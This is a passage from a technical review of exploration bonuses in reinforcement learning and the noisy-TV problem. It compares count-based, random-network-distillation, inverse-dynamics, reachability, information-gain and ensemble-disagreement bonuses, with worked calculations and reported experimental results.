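*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty in terms of a decision and a loss, a number that measures how badly the decision turns out. The agent's uncertainty is the loss it expects when it makes the best decision its beliefs allow. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is surprisal. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty would fall, on average, if the agent collected unlimited further data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy the agent uses to collect the data.

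Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the agent's policy, which is a particular difficulty in exploration because the bonus is meant to change that policy. The agent's uncertainty about the corridors is irreducible if it will stay at the television but reducible if it will walk around. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that the policy stops mattering only under strict conditions, including a model that can represent the truth, exact updating of beliefs, and data from across the input space.

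The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can change even when the outcome's probability does not. In Young's example, someone has tossed two fair coins, one red and one blue, out of sight. The agent wants to predict the red coin, and its hypotheses are about the blue one. Knowing how the blue coin landed would not help, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. Then someone tells the agent whether the two coins match. The chance that the red coin shows heads is still 50%, but knowing how the blue coin landed would now reveal the answer, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

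*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and argues that the distinction is a decision about where to stop refining a model, not a property of the world. That may be too strong if radioactive decay is as random as physicists think, but it fairly describes the position of an agent that has only its own observations.

### The dispute over the formula

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) also object to the entropy formula itself in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, citing the cases in the last two rows of the coin table. The formula gives only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty for an agent that considers every bias equally likely, and so seems to know nothing, but the maximum of 1 bit for an agent that has narrowed the possibilities to two. The researchers conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than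 ignorance.

This objection is serious if the aim is to measure how much an agent knows. It matters less for an exploration bonus, which has to value the next observation. An agent that knows a coin has either two heads or two tails learns which from one toss, while an agent with no idea of the bias learns much less. Wimmer and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, and they note that earlier researchers proposed the formula for choosing which data to collect.

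Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the aleatoric term is more troubling for exploration. The term averages over the agent's current beliefs, so it only estimates the true noise, and the estimate may be poor when the agent knows little. An agent that considers every bias of a coin equally likely estimates the noise at 0.72 bits, although the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1. When they trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data, in three of four cases the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the data grew, even though the noise in the images had not changed. If exploring agents overestimate noise in the same way, a bonus that subtracts the estimate may subtract too much early on, when the agent most needs to explore.

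Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the terms have no agreed meaning. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between hypotheses call it maximal for the coin with two heads or two tails, while those who count the remaining hypotheses call it nearly minimal. Others define it by distance from the training data, and the example doesn't give enough information to measure it that way.

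Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who estimated both kinds of uncertainty for image classifiers. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that they rank the images identically. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* adds that this held for all twelve methods tested. A bonus based on such an estimate could easily reward noise.

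But these correlations may reflect the estimators or the images more than the distinction itself. A photograph that is both blurred and unusual can have high uncertainty of both kinds. A noisy television that an agent has watched 10,000 times should separate the two much more clearly, since it has high aleatoric uncertainty and hardly any epistemic uncertainty. Correlations across photographs don't show whether an estimator would judge the television correctly.

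Kirchhof and colleagues object mainly to using the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty for chatbots, which can resolve apparently irreducible uncertainty by asking a question. They accept that the distinction is still useful during training, particularly for choosing which data to collect, as long as researchers define exactly what they mean. An exploring agent has to make much the same choice about which data to collect.

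Some experiments also support this use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares choosing new training examples by highest total entropy with choosing them by highest mutual information. Models trained on examples chosen by mutual information made better predictions, even though mutual information was often a poor estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would fall in the long run. In simple simulations, it was a better guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. The paper does not claim that this holds everywhere. But a surprisal bonus equals total entropy on average when the agent's forecasts are accurate, so this is evidence that separating out the epistemic part can help.

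Hou and colleagues start by assuming that the next observation is a fixed function of the state and action, plus noise that is independent of how the environment works. This assumption makes the distinction exact, although they still call estimating the two parts from experience extremely challenging. Static from a strong pseudo-random generator then counts as noise for any agent that can't find the seed, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. The same assumption could be a serious mistake with the boiler door, because an agent that treats the door as noise has no reason to look for the thermometer.

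## Bonuses for novelty and for what the agent can control

Some remedies for the noisy-TV problem change what the agent counts or has to predict, so that it gets a smaller bonus for noise. These remedies don't require an estimate of uncertainty.

### Counting the pictures on a television

Suppose each press of a remote control brings up one of K equally likely pictures, and the bonus for a picture the agent has seen n times is 1/√n. After N presses the agent has seen each picture about N/K times, so the next press earns about

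1/√(N/K) = √(K/N).

The formula holds once N is well above K. With 30 pictures, the bonus drops below 0.1 after 3,000 presses and below 0.01 after 300,000. A surprisal bonus for the same television never falls below log 30, or about 3.4.

The television still takes up some of the agent's time. Suppose the maze's corridors consist of 300 cells, the agent earns the same kind of bonus for visiting them, and walking takes no time. An agent that always goes for the largest bonus will see each picture roughly as often as it visits each cell. It will therefore spend about 9% of its time at a television with 30 pictures, and about 91% at one with 3,000.

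Static is far worse. A 10 by 10 grid of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the agent would have to see each one about 100 times for that pattern's bonus to fall to 0.1. At a thousand frames per second, the first repeated frame would take about 45,000 years to appear on average, and until then the agent would earn the full bonus of 1 for every frame.

### Counting images that never repeat

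Exact counts are of little use with images, even without a television, because the agent will see most images at most once. In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues describe pseudo-counts, a generalisation they credit to Bellemare and colleagues (2016). A density model learns how probable each observation is, and the agent calculates a count from how that probability changes. A new observation can then have a high count if similar ones have appeared before.

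A simple table of frequencies shows how to turn a probability into a count. An observation that has appeared N times in n steps has a frequency of ρ = N/n. One more appearance raises this to ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Eliminating n gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The agent can apply this formula to the probability the density model assigns to an observation before and after the model trains on it once. If the probability rises from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10. If it rises from 1% to 2%, the model has learned much more from the observation, and the pseudo-count is about 1.

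How well pseudo-counts handle static depends on the density model. Suppose the model treats the 100 pixels as independent and records only how often each one is white. After n frames of static, training on one more frame raises the model's probability for that frame by a factor of about (1 + 1/n)¹⁰⁰. With n = 10,000, the factor is about 1.01, which makes the pseudo-count about 100 and the bonus about 0.1, even though the agent has never seen the frame before. With exact counts, it would take about 10³² frames for the bonus to fall that low.

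But this model would give the same low bonus to a drawing of a key on that screen, because it assigns every pattern of pixels the same probability. A useful density model has to treat frames of static as alike and still tell apart the images that matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) claim in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that novelty bonuses based on counts, and their extensions to continuous observations, attract the agent to unpredictable scenery just as prediction error does. This is true of exact counts, but whether it is true of pseudo-counts depends on how the density model generalises.

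Burda and colleagues report that the 2016 pseudo-count agent explored 15 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge and reached a best score of 6,600, a record at the time.

### Predicting the output of a random network

Random network distillation also rewards novelty, but it needs no density model. It works as follows:

1. The designer creates a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never trains it. The target turns any observation into a list of numbers.
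2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to produce the same numbers.
3. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs.
4. Training on the observations the agent has collected reduces this distance, both for those observations and for similar ones.

The target's numbers have no useful meaning. Neural networks usually predict better on inputs that resemble their training data, and the method relies on this. Burda and colleagues checked it with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples grew.

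A good enough training method could remove the bonus everywhere by finding a predictor that matches the target on every possible input, such as one with the target's own weights. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not generalise this far.

The method resists randomness because its predictor receives an observation that has already arrived, instead of predicting the next one, and the target always produces the same output for a given observation. The error therefore has no noise floor. The designer can also rule out misspecification by choosing a predictor that can represent the target exactly.

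This deals with the problem at the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent with the prediction-error bonus got stuck. Sticky actions still make the next room random. But once the agent has seen both rooms many times, the predictor matches the target on both, and stepping back and forth earns almost no bonus.

### Twenty-two rooms and a skull

The agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, well above the 4,753 that Burda and colleagues give for an average human player. They believed it was the first method to beat that figure without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one longer training run visited all 24 and completed the level once. Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play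 at 60 frames per second.

The bonus helped less with long-term plans. To finish the first level, the agent must open two final doors, but the level has six doors and only four single-use keys. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. It rarely did so. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus handles the consequences of short-term decisions well but cannot handle coordinated decisions over long periods.

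Burda and colleagues also noticed a behavior they call "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the extrinsic rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, which would keep the bonus high.

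Two other features of the set-up may have contributed. The positions of the agent and the skull combine into many slightly different images, so the skull resembles a television with many pictures. In these experiments, the agent's bonuses also continued after "game over", so it lost less future bonus by dying than it would have if they had stopped there.

### Why static can still look new

The argument from a deterministic target works for observations that repeat. A frame of static almost never repeats, so the predictor has to match the target on an input it has not seen, and the bonus depends on how well the predictor generalises from earlier frames.

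If the target were a linear function of 100 pixels, 101 suitable frames would be enough to determine it, and later frames of static would earn no bonus. If the target were a giant table with an unrelated random entry for every pattern, no number of frames would help predict its output for a new one. A real network lies between these extremes, so the predictor may eventually learn to match the target's output on static, but the method doesn't guarantee that this happens quickly.

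The maze experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, mentioned earlier, tested random network distillation on noise that the agent does not control. The agent starts in the top left of a four-room maze and must reach the bottom right. Its observation includes an extra coordinate that changes randomly at every step in the bottom-left room and is zero everywhere else. To measure coverage, the researchers divided the continuous space into 121 cells without the noise and 371 with it, so the noise adds 250 cells.

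The other agent used SGCRL, a goal-reaching method with no explicit bonus. The agent heads for states whose learned representations are similar to the goal's, and training reduces this similarity for states it has visited without finding the goal.

| | Random network distillation | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cells visited without noise | 82% of 121 | 90% of 121 |
| Cells visited with noise | 91% of 371 | 36% of 371 |
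| Success rate without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Fall in success rate with noise | about 11% | about 8% |

High coverage is a bad sign in the noisy maze. Only 96 of the 371 cells lie outside the noisy room, so the agent with the novelty bonus must have visited at least 240 combinations of position and noise inside it. It also kept spending more time there than SGCRL did, even after finding the goal.

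Noise may be only part of the explanation. In a second experiment, the agent controlled the extra coordinate, which had no randomness but was useless for reaching the goal. The agent with the novelty bonus again covered more of the enlarged maze, 65% compared with 40%. A novelty bonus sends the agent to whatever it has not seen, so some of its time in the noisy room may be ordinary exploration of a larger space. SGCRL also has an advantage over many agents because it is given its goal state from the start.

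### A random target with a known average

Random network distillation has another weakness, unrelated to the noisy-TV problem. It can give very different bonuses to two states that the agent has visited equally often, because the prediction error depends on how training happens to go. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, tie the bonus more closely to the visit count by deliberately making the target random.

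At each visit to a state, their target outputs a random draw from a bell curve whose mean μ depends on the state and whose variance σ² is the same everywhere. After n visits, the predictor's best output is the average of the n draws it has seen. The squared distance between this estimate and μ is σ²/n on average. Fang and colleagues use this squared distance as the bonus, so with σ = 1 it should be around 0.01 after a hundred visits.

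The earlier split of squared error explains why adding noise helps. The error on each draw consists of the variance, which never shrinks, and the distance between the prediction and the true average, which shrinks as the agent learns. Fang and colleagues can leave out the variance because they created the noise and know its average. The same method doesn't work for a television, because nobody can tell the agent the average in advance.

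If σ is zero, the method becomes ordinary random network distillation. A 2024 method that uses several fixed random targets approaches this method as the number of targets grows. The proof that the bonus follows 1/n treats each state separately, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will produce related outputs for similar states.

In Montezuma's Revenge the new method averaged 8,239 points, against 6,829 for the method with several targets and 5,494 for ordinary random network distillation. It also led in Private Eye but lost to the method with several targets in Gravitar. Burda and colleagues' own agents averaged 8,152 points with the original method, and 10,070 in a larger experiment, so the margin over that method depends heavily on the baseline. None of the twelve main tasks adds a noisy television. A frame of static would still be a new input for this predictor, so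 there is little reason to expect the new method to be immune to the problem.

### Predicting only what reveals the agent's action

Pathak and colleagues keep the prediction-error bonus but change what the world model has to predict. They distinguish changes that the agent controls, changes that it doesn't control but that affect it (such as another driver's car moving), and changes that it neither controls nor is affected by (such as leaves moving in a breeze). In their view, a good bonus should respond to the first two kinds of change but not the third.

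Their method trains three parts together. An encoder turns each observation into 288 features. An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. A forward model takes the first observation's features and the action, and predicts the second observation's features. The bonus is proportional to the forward model's squared error.

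The guessing task determines which features are useful. Leaves move in the same way whether the agent turns left or right, so they don't help the inverse model guess the action, and training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. If the encoder leaves them out, the forward model doesn't have to predict them, and the agent gets no bonus for watching them.

A little theory makes this exact. Suppose the state has a part c that the agent can influence and a part e that changes by itself, and write c′ and e′ for their values one step later. The probability of the next state is then P(c′ | c, a) × P(e′ | e). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent took action a, given everything before and after, is proportional to

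π(a | c, e) × P(c′ | c, a) × P(e′ | e),

where π is the agent's policy. The last factor is the same for every action, so it cancels. If the policy also ignores e, then e drops out completely, and a perfect inverse model needs only c and c′.

The encoder may still learn to represent the leaves if the policy depends on them. For example, if the agent tends to turn left when the leaves blow left, the leaves help predict its action.

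The guessing task can also discard useful information. Where another driver's car goes next may matter a great deal to the agent, but it reveals little about which way the agent just turned. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues warn that the features learned this way may miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

The features may omit even the agent's own position. Suppose an agent in a long corridor can step left, step right or stand still. To infer its action, the inverse model needs only the remainder when the position is divided by 3, because each action changes that remainder differently. Features that record only this remainder make cells 1, 4 and 7 identical. A forward model could then predict the whole corridor after seeing three cells, and the bonus would disappear long before the agent reached the end.

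One fix is to give the inverse model two observations several steps apart and train it to guess the first action. The encoder then has to record more about the position, because the remainder is the same after three steps to the right as after standing still. Even without this fix, a network trained on images may keep much more information than it needs to guess the action.

### Why a remote control gets through the filter

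The theory assumes that e changes by itself. But with a remote control, the picture changes only when the agent presses the button, so a change is strong evidence that the agent pressed it. If the encoder processes one image at a time, its features must record which picture is on the screen for the inverse model to detect a change. The forward model then has to predict the next picture, which it can't do, so the bonus stays high.

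Inverse-dynamics features filter out leaves because the agent doesn't control them, but they preserve random changes that the agent causes. Consistent with this, Burda and colleagues found that agents using these features slowed drastically in a Unity maze when they had a button that changed the TV channel. The agent that learned to fire its weapon in Savinov and colleagues' mazes also used inverse-dynamics features. Firing changes the picture immediately, so the inverse model can easily identify that action.

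Action-dependent noise can also come from the agent's own movements. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, chance partly determines where each movement takes it. The features are supposed to capture the robot's position, so they can't leave out the effects of slipping. Sticky actions at a doorway in Montezuma's Revenge create the same problem.

### Novelty as distance

Savinov and colleagues give their agent a bonus for an observation only if reaching it from any observation in the agent's memory would take more than a few actions. This bonus doesn't depend on predicting the future. A new picture on the television is one button press away from the old one, so it should not count as novel, however surprising it is. The method should therefore treat a television with K pictures as one place, whereas a count-based bonus treats it as K places.

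The agent starts each episode with an empty memory. A network compares its current observation with every observation in memory and estimates, for each pair, the probability that one is within reach of the other, which in the main experiments meant within five actions. The network is trained on pairs of observations from the agent's own walks. Pairs no more than five actions apart are positive examples, and pairs much further apart are negative ones. Because these walks can include button presses, the network can learn that different pictures may be only one action apart.

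The agent then combines the estimates into a single score C. The highest estimate would be the natural choice, but one mistake could make a new place look familiar, so Savinov and colleagues use the 90th percentile. The bonus is

α(β − C),

with α = 0.03 and β = 0.5 in the maze experiments. A place with C = 0.1 earns 0.012, and a place with C = 0.9 costs the agent 0.012. Observations that earn a positive bonus go into memory, which holds up to 200 of them. The agent forgets everything at the end of the episode, so the same corridor can earn a bonus again in the next one.

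In randomly generated mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal, each visit to the goal was worth 10 points. Agents with no bonus averaged 8.6 points, and agents with Pathak and colleagues' bonus averaged 11.2. Agents with the reachability bonus averaged 24.7 with a comparison network trained beforehand on random walks, and 40.5 with one trained alongside the policy.

The difference was even clearer when they removed the extrinsic reward and measured how much of the maze the agents covered. The reachability agent with the pre-trained network scored 475, an agent with no reward of any kind scored 191, and the agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus scored 72. This last agent's coverage rose early in training and then fell as it learned to fire its weapon.

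Removing the weapon raised the agent's score only slightly, to 87. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that this agent stayed close to walls with varied textures because turning there changes the view most. The textures and layout were new in every episode, so the model could not predict what the next turn would reveal, and ordinary walls may have had the same effect as a noisy television.

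### The same agents with a television

The tests described earlier, with static in the corner of the agent's view, also included versions in which a button brought up a random animal photograph from a set of 3, 10 or 30. The table gives the average scores Savinov and colleagues report for most of these versions. The agent in the last row earns its bonus for visiting new map coordinates, which the other agents can't see.

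| Source of bonus | No television | 3 photographs | 30 photographs | Constant static | Static on a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 23.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Reachability, pre-trained | 26.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Reachability, trained alongside | 41.6 | 24.3 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Map coordinates | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

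The reachability agents did best in every version among those without access to the map, but they also lost points. The agent in the last row lost about a third of its score in every version, even though a television can't affect its bonus for map coordinates. This is presumably because noisy images make any policy harder to learn, which would help explain the reachability agents' losses too.

With constant static, the reachability agent that trained its network alongside the policy also lost about a third, so the static seems to have done little harm to its bonus. It lost 55% with static on a button and 56% with 30 photographs. The button may have distracted the agent somewhat, or the comparison network may have made more mistakes when the picture changed suddenly. The agent with no bonus also did slightly worse with the button than with constant static, so some of the extra loss may be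 unrelated to the bonus.

In theory, the inverse-dynamics agent's features should filter out constant static but let through static triggered by a button. The agent scored almost the same with both, and it lost about as many points as the agent with no bonus. These scores are therefore little evidence that the filter worked or that button-triggered static got past it. The firing and the Unity maze are better evidence of the weakness.

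Defining novelty as distance also denies the agent a bonus for anything it could learn while staying in one place. A control panel with a hundred buttons and a changing display may be worth studying, but each reading is only one button press away from the last. Unless a button opens the way to somewhere new, the agent gets no more bonus for studying the panel than for watching static.

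## Bonuses for information gain and for disagreement between models

A bonus for information gain rewards observations that change the agent's beliefs. Unlike a bonus based on distance, it would reward the agent for pressing the control panel's buttons, and the reward would stop once the agent had learned what they did. The reward for watching static should also stop, because a good model's beliefs about static soon stop changing.

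### What one flip teaches

Suppose the agent has a set of hypotheses θ about its environment and gives each one a probability. An observation Y changes these probabilities from p(θ) to p(θ | Y) by Bayes' rule. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones:

information gain = average of log [p(θ | Y) / p(θ)],

where the average over θ uses the new probabilities. It is zero if the observation changes nothing. Before the observation, the agent can average this quantity over all the outcomes it considers possible. The result is the expected information gain, which equals the mutual information in the earlier split of a forecast's entropy.

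For the earlier coin, the agent starts out believing that every bias θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so its beliefs form a flat line of height 1. Seeing one head makes a bias towards heads more plausible and turns the flat line into a slope of height 2θ. The divergence is the integral of 2θ log₂(2θ) from 0 to 1, which is about 0.28 bits. A tail gives the mirror image and the same divergence, so this is also the expected gain, as in the earlier table.

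After 98 flips, half of them heads, the agent's beliefs form a narrow peak around 0.5. One more head moves its centre by only half a percentage point, so the expected gain has fallen to about 0.007 bits.

After n flips, the next flip gives about 0.72/n bits of information about the coin's bias. Averaged over all possible biases, the total gain from n flips is roughly half the base-2 logarithm of n, minus 0.6. That is 2.7 bits for the first 100 flips, 6 bits for 10,000 and 9.4 bits for a million. The total has no upper limit, but each tenfold increase in flips adds only 1.7 bits. By comparison, a fair coin's surprisal over a million flips adds up to about a million bits.

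With a discount factor of 0.99, flipping the coin forever is worth at most 100 times the information gain from the next flip. After 1,000 flips, this upper limit is about 0.07 bits, so the agent should leave for any nearby corridor where it expects to gain 0.1 bits.

### A limit on what noise can pay

If the agent has a finite number of hypotheses, its total expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs, because each gain is an expected fall in its uncertainty about θ, which can't drop below zero. An agent with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect at most 1,000 steps with a gain of 0.01 bits or more, whatever its policy and however noisy its environment.

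This is why noise can't keep attracting a Bayesian agent with a correct model, meaning one that includes the true process among its hypotheses and starts with reasonable probabilities. The limit doesn't apply to the coin, because it has infinitely many possible biases, but the information gained from flipping it still shrinks quickly.

The guarantee can be useless in practice if the hypotheses are too flexible. The screen of static with 100 black or white pixels is an example. If the agent's model treats the pixels as 100 separate coins, a frame is worth 100 times as much as a flip, or about 72/n bits. A different model might treat the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns as the faces of a single die and consider every set of probabilities for the faces equally likely. Each frame would then still be worth about 0.6 bits after more frames than anyone could watch. Both models include the true process, but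 only the first generalises from one frame to another.

### Early agents that went to the noise

An agent that seeks information still explores random transitions at first, because it can learn their probabilities. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, tested this in a chain of ten states. In each of the first nine states, nine of the ten actions do nothing and the tenth moves the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sends the agent to one of the ten states at random. The bonus was the change in the agent's estimated transition probabilities, which shrinks roughly as 1/n after n observations of the same action in the same state.

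The agent learned to go straight to the random state from every other state. This was the right choice, because Storck and colleagues wanted an accurate model of the probabilities and nearly all the remaining uncertainty was there. After 262,144 steps, the total divergence between the estimated and true probabilities was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for an agent that acted at random. The curious agent did worse early on, with an error of about 68 after 1,024 steps, compared with 3 for the random agent. In a similar chain of 100 states, the curious agent needed 26 million steps to approach the true entropy, and the random agent needed 1.6 billion.

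This bonus would work poorly in a maze. It is zero the first time the agent tries an action, and it stays zero if the action always has the same result, because the estimated probability is 1 from the first try. In a maze with fixed corridors and one coin, only the coin would produce a bonus. A Bayesian agent, by contrast, gains information from a first visit because it was unsure where the action led. Storck and colleagues mention experiments in which curiosity helped an agent with its task in one environment and slowed it down in another.

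### Knowledge-seeking agents

Some theorists study agents with unlimited computing power that receive no extrinsic reward and seek only knowledge. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes several of these agents, which start with a broad class of possible environments and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In 2011, Orseau proposed an agent that receives surprisal as its reward. He later acknowledged in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever" (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013). Its successor receives information gain instead. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that this agent doesn't treat noise as information. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions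 it doesn't take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the two agents have the same aim in deterministic environments. If every hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome, an agent can be surprised only because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The first agent's flaw therefore appears only when some hypotheses include chance. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both agents are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in all computable deterministic environments.

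An agent can also use information gain to decide when to explore, as well as where. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent, BayesExp, that normally pursues extrinsic reward. It explores for a limited period only if the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. With a threshold of 0.1 bits and a period of 100 steps, the coin stops triggering exploration after about 670 flips. Aslanides and colleagues stress that these agents are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms.

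### Beliefs about a neural network

In practice, an agent's world model is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, too many for exact Bayesian updating. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates the update by representing the agent's beliefs about each weight as a separate bell curve, whose width represents the agent's uncertainty. After each observation, it calculates how training on that observation would shift and reshape the curves. The bonus is the divergence between the new curves and the old ones.

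They tested this on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as getting a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, but the new bonus helped considerably.

The quality of the approximation affects the result. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced the method's network with one that represents uncertainty better and left the policy training unchanged. Exploration improved considerably on all three test tasks.

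Normalizing the bonus weakens its protection against noise. Houthooft and colleagues divide each bonus by the typical size of recent ones, using the median bonus from each of a fixed number of past trajectories. If an agent has spent most of its recent time flipping a coin, the typical bonus is that of a coin flip, so dividing by it brings the bonus for another flip back to about 1, however little the agent still learns. A new corridor would still earn more, but the coin's bonus no longer fades relative to extrinsic reward.

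### Disagreement as a substitute

An ensemble of several separately trained world models offers a simpler stand-in for Bayesian beliefs. In a familiar place, all the models have had enough data to make similar predictions. In an unfamiliar one, their predictions depend on accidents of training and differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, turn this into a bonus, following an older idea for choosing training examples called query by committee. The method works as follows:

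1. The designer creates five networks with different random starting weights. Each one predicts the features of the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. The agent acts for a while and records what happens.
3. Each network trains on its own random sample of these records, drawn with replacement, to reduce its prediction error.
4. The bonus for an action is the variance of the five predictions.
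5. The agent trains its policy on this bonus and collects more data.

Suppose each network sees n independent frames from a noisy television and predicts their average. If a pixel has variance σ², the average of n frames has variance σ²/n, so the networks' predictions get closer together as n grows. After 100 frames, the disagreement is 1% of the noise variance, while the prediction error stays close to its noise floor of σ².

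Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the networks' errors, but this worked much worse. If the true value is 0 and two networks predict −1 and 1, their errors are the same size even though their predictions are far apart.

Disagreement falls at the same rate as information gain, but like squared error it depends on the scale of the outcomes. After 100 frames, the static described earlier, with 200 random pixels and a total variance of 50, still produces a disagreement of 0.5, compared with 0.0025 for a coin coded as 0 or 1.

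An ensemble also takes more compute to train. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters and a single world model had 2.65 million.

### Tests of disagreement with noise

Pathak and colleagues first compared prediction error and disagreement as bonuses on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another image of a 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the random transitions however much data the model had. The disagreement between the five networks fell almost to zero for both kinds of transition. This test shows that the disagreement bonus fades, but no agent had to choose between noise and something else.

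Their second test used a version of the Unity maze with a television and a button that brings up random images. The agents received extrinsic reward for reaching the goal as well as a bonus. Agents with the disagreement bonus did about as well as those with a prediction-error bonus when there was no television, and better when there was one. Episodes could start anywhere in the maze, so some were presumably much easier than those in Burda and colleagues' test, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. Pathak and colleagues report how well the agents did on the task, but not how long they watched the television.

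The third test used Atari games with sticky actions, meaning that the game repeated the agent's previous action half the time. The agents trained on the bonus alone, and the game score was used only to judge how well they explored. The disagreement bonus outperformed prediction error overall. In Pong it started slightly more slowly but reached a higher score. Estimating uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network worked less well than using the ensemble, which suggests that the method of estimating uncertainty matters a good deal. In ordinary Atari games, which are close to deterministic, the ensemble did about as well as earlier methods or slightly better.

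Pathak and colleagues also tested the disagreement bonus on a physical robot arm. After 700 practice interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for an agent with a prediction-error bonus. However, the two learning agents also trained their policies differently. Disagreement doesn't depend on the next observation, so the researchers could calculate directly how a small change in the action would affect the bonus. The agent with the prediction-error bonus had to learn this by trial and error. The robot result is therefore weak evidence about noise, but the maze and Atari results are good evidence that disagreement helps.

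### The floor under disagreement

Pathak and colleagues argue that the networks all converge to the mean of a noisy outcome, which removes their disagreement. This is true if each network averages everything it has seen. But designers often train networks with a constant step size, which makes recent examples count more than old ones.

Take a single prediction m. On seeing an outcome y, the network closes a fixed share a of the gap:

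new m = (1 − a) × m + a × y.

If V is the variance of m and σ² is the variance of y, then after one update the variance of m is

(1 − a)²V + a²σ².

The prediction stops becoming more reliable when this equals V. Solving for V gives

V = σ² × a/(2 − a).

If the networks train on independent samples, their predictions fluctuate independently, and V is also the expected variance between them. With five networks, the measured variance is on average a fifth lower than V if the designer divides by five instead of four, as Pathak and colleagues do. The table leaves out this correction.

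| Share of the gap closed per update | Floor as a share of the noise variance | Floor for static with variance 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.025 |

So disagreement has a noise floor too, although a much lower one than prediction error. An orderly corridor has no such floor, because every update brings the prediction closer to the same correct answer. Once the agent knows the rest of its world, the television is again the best source of bonus. A low floor helps if the agent also has extrinsic reward, since the television's bonus may be too small to outweigh it. It doesn't help an agent that has only the bonus, and rescaling the bonus to a standard size can undo the advantage.

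The floor depends on the networks training on different samples. If they all trained on the same frames in the same order, each update would multiply the gaps between their predictions by 1 − a, and the disagreement would vanish even though the predictions kept changing. If the noise in their samples has correlation ρ, the floor is (1 − ρ) times the figure in the table. Giving each network its own random sample keeps the ensemble diverse in unfamiliar places, but it also helps sustain disagreement about noise.

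A designer could reduce the step size over time. With a step size of 1/n after n observations, the prediction is their exact average and the disagreement falls as σ²/n. But a neural network normally uses one step size for everything, so the small steps that suit a familiar television would also slow learning in a newly discovered room. With a fixed step size, averaging each update over many independent frames reduces the disagreement that remains but doesn't eliminate it.

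This calculation is for a single number, but a real network's predictions affect one another. The share a also differs from the learning rate that a designer sets, because it depends on the network and its inputs. In the digit experiment, the disagreement fell almost to zero, so the floor there must have been low. Whether the floor matters elsewhere depends on how strong the noise is and what other rewards the agent can get.

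### Looking ahead, and weighing disagreement against noise

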